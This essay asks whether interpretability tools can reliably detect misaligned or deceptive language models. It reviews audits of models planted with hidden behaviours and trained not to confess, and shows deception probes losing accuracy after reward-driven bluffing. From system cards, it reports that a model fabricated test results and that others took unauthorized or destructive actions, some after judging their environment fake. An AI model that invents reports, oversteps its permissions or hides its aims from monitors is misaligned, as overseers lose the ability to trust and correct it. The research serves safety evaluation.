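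AI developers have moved towards a norm of not training chains of thought to "look nice". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers prefer this, all else equal. Even this mild rule has been hard to keep. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Amodei's company exposed chains of thought to its training signals in several models, including Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In the two later models, a technical error caused the exposure and went unnoticed for a long time.

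Avoiding such errors may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training on answers alone can also make chains of thought look safer than they are. A company that adopted Amodei's rule for internals would similarly have to check that its training systems followed the rule and, even if they did, that its probes still worked.

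## Is interpretability reliable enough to serve as the test?

In 2023 Amodei thought interpretability was nowhere near ready to serve as an independent check on alignment. By April 2025 he could report that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case researchers had found at most about 3% of them.

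Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but Amodei bet that a true "MRI for AI" would take until some time between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his own forecasts, developers may have to judge extremely capable models years before that tool exists.

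### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers usually test an auditing tool by planting a flaw in a model and asking people or AI agents to find it. Amodei's optimism rested partly on an exercise of this kind, which Anthropic published in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One team trained a model to exploit known biases in the systems that score answers during training, and four other teams tried to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Some of the successful teams made good use of sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't isolate what interpretability contributed.

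Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. This gave 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

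The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0% without using the audited model's internals. In this tool, a second model wrote many varied text fragments, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or altered a model's internals did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations, and tools that had helped with easy models often lowered success rates on the hardest ones. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Pushing the model's activations towards honesty cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%.

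Some of the failures came from the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal accurate clues that the agent then ignored, lost among the noise, or failed to turn into a guess. Haiku 4.5 is also a fairly small model, and a stronger investigator might learn more from the same readings.

An auditing tool can also seem more useful than it is. If a model would have revealed its flaw to anyone who asked properly, finding that flaw using internals is weak evidence that internals are useful. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to address this problem. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to read ten facts and answer yes or no using a hidden rule based on one to four of them. For example, a model might agree to break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models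 learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation that cited irrelevant facts, and a third weren't trained to explain it. An agent saw ten of a model's answers, with or without readings from one tool, and then predicted the model's answers to 90 other questions.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they didn't, the best internal tools improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools use gradients to measure how much the decision would shift if each fact changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a method that decodes a model's half-finished predictions gave no reliable benefit. These methods seem to have mostly detected which facts were in the prompt rather than which ones drove the decision.

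Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help an ideal auditor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's reading adds about the model's next answer, beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's earlier answers and explanations. If the reading only repeats what the auditor could learn by asking the model, both I and the gain are zero. Interpretability is therefore most valuable when a model's account of itself is missing or false, which is also the case Amodei cares about. Even in that case, the gains in this experiment were small.

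### Would the tools find a natural flaw?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. When researchers train a model narrowly to have one odd trait, the trait tends to stand out in its activations. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to keep a secret word. An auditor can often find the word by listing the concepts active just before the model replies and picking out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. But a natural flaw is often a reaction to something in the conversation, so nothing looks out of place.

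Their own experiment studied flaws that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator pick out unexpected behaviour and edit the prompt to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random number in a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The cause was the names of two parameters, "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

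Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult one of three tools: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions. The result held for two audited models and for agents from three companies, and it still held after Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to find better prompts and settings. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly included a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

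This is a bad sign for using these tools to explain a model's behavior, though it doesn't rule out the kind of scan Amodei wants. The agents could read activations but not alter them, and altering them is one of the main ways to establish a cause. A test for dishonesty may also not need to explain why a model said something false, only to show that the model represented the statement as false while making it.

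### Does a probe stay accurate if nobody trains on it?

Amodei's 2023 scheme assumed that a normally trained model's internals are not intentionally working against the person reading them. Even if that is true, the readings can still be wrong, as an experiment on bluffing shows.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model with three billion parameters that solves logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives the model some facts, some rules and a goal, and the model must say whether the goal follows. If it answers "underivable", it must list everything that does follow, and it earns a reward r only if a checker accepts the list. If it answers "derivable" without a valid proof, it still earns a smaller reward b. So when the goal doesn't follow, the model can bluff by answering "derivable" and be certain of earning b.

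If the model's lists are right with probability p and a correct list earns r, an honest attempt earns pr on average. A bluff earns b, so training should favour bluffing when pr is less than b. Before this training, p was 0.77 on the easier puzzles, so bluffing earned more reward whenever b was more than 77% of r. Models did collapse into bluffing when pr started well below b, but some recovered when it started just below b, because their lists improved quickly enough.

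Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to read from the models' activations whether the goal followed, and they never used it in the reward. In the ten models that collapsed on the easier puzzles, the probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, so the models still represented the truth while answering falsely.

But the scores had shifted, so with its original cutoff the probe classed 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, which was also what the models now tended to answer. An auditor looking for disagreements between the probe and the answers would have missed many of the bluffs, and in some models nearly all of them. In the models that ended up honest, the same cutoff was still 91% to 99.6% accurate.

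Choosing a new cutoff would fix this. That is easy with logic puzzles because the researchers know the right answers, but an auditor looking for a hidden motive might have no known cases from which to choose one. The probe also had an easier task than a general lie detector, since it detected a fact about one kind of puzzle and had been fitted to puzzles of that kind. Taufeeque and colleagues tested general deception probes after training on coding tasks and found that the probes had lost much of their ability even to rank cases.

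### What is an unreliable check worth?

Nanda, who then led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) that neither interpretability nor any other current approach was on course to detect deception with high reliability. The tools introduce errors of their own, researchers have few ways to check them, and failing to find deception doesn't prove there is none. In February 2026 he still regarded the role of interpretability in system cards, the reports companies publish on new models, as experimental.

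He still wanted interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Even a mediocre scan can be well worth having, provided it fails on different models from the other tests. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20% of misaligned models and a scan misses 60%. If the two kinds of miss are independent, only 12% of misaligned models get past both. But if every model that gets past the behavioural tests also gets past the scan, the figure stays at 20% and the scan adds nothing.

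### What does inspection contribute before a release?

Anthropic now regularly inspects its models' internals when it assesses them. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

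Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a search for places where the model's internals differed from or went beyond what it wrote. An investigator built on Claude read transcripts with the help of a natural language autoencoder. Claude then sorted the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way of running code. The translated activations indicated that it knew it was inventing the experiment, which is worse than being confused. In some other transcripts, the model seemed to conclude that its environment was fake and then took an unauthorized action. In others, it seemed to settle on a harmful action before reasoning at length about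 whether to take it. Anthropic had seen similar behavior in earlier models and judged that none of it indicated a significant misalignment concern.

This falls well short of a full independent scan. The investigator looked at transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model rather than the version Anthropic released. The inspection could therefore provide more information about known problems, but it had little chance of detecting misalignment in a model that behaved well.

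It also did not determine the overall verdict. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also suggests that interpretability plays a limited part. It gives four arguments that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Three concern Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, and the training it actually used. The fourth is the alignment assessment, which includes inspection of internals as one part in the system card.

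The risk rating for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, stayed at "low", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed. But cheema (2026) reports, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that 43% of the transcripts from the model's automated behavioural audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for internal awareness of being tested, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These scores come from inspecting the model's internals, and a score of 6 or more is supposed to mean that the readings link the awareness to a concrete choice the model made.

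This is useful to know because it gives readers a reason to put less trust in the behavioural results. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. The results from Karvonen and colleagues raise another doubt. In their experiment, the natural language autoencoder's readings rarely stated that one thing caused another. If the readings here are similar, the AI judge that assigns the scores must often be inferring the causal link. Altering the model's sense of being observed and watching what it does, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, would give better evidence.

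### Does Anthropic keep the findings out of training?

In the September system card, Anthropic doesn't say whether it kept the inspection's findings out of training, either in its description of the inspection or in its short training summary. Mowshowitz saw no meaningful difference between the training summary for the 5.2 models and earlier ones. Inspecting an early snapshot leaves time to act on the findings before release. In his 2025 footnote, Amodei allows this if it is done sparingly, but an outsider can't tell from the two system card passages whether Anthropic did it, or how often.

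Research at Anthropic does use internals in training. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues compared a model's activations when it displayed a trait, such as sycophancy, with its activations when it didn't, which gave them a direction corresponding to the trait. They then added the sycophancy direction to the model's activations while fine-tuning it on data that would normally make it more sycophantic. Because the added direction already pushed the model towards sycophancy, fine-tuning instilled less of the trait. Once they removed the direction, the model was less sycophantic than it would have been after ordinary fine-tuning. They also used such directions to flag training data likely to cause a bad trait.

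These experiments used small open models, so they don't conflict with the footnote. The method also differs from training against a probe, because the loss doesn't include a score for the trait and so doesn't directly reward disguising it. But the method is meant to stop the model from moving in a particular direction, so a later reading of that same direction would be poor evidence that the trait was gone.
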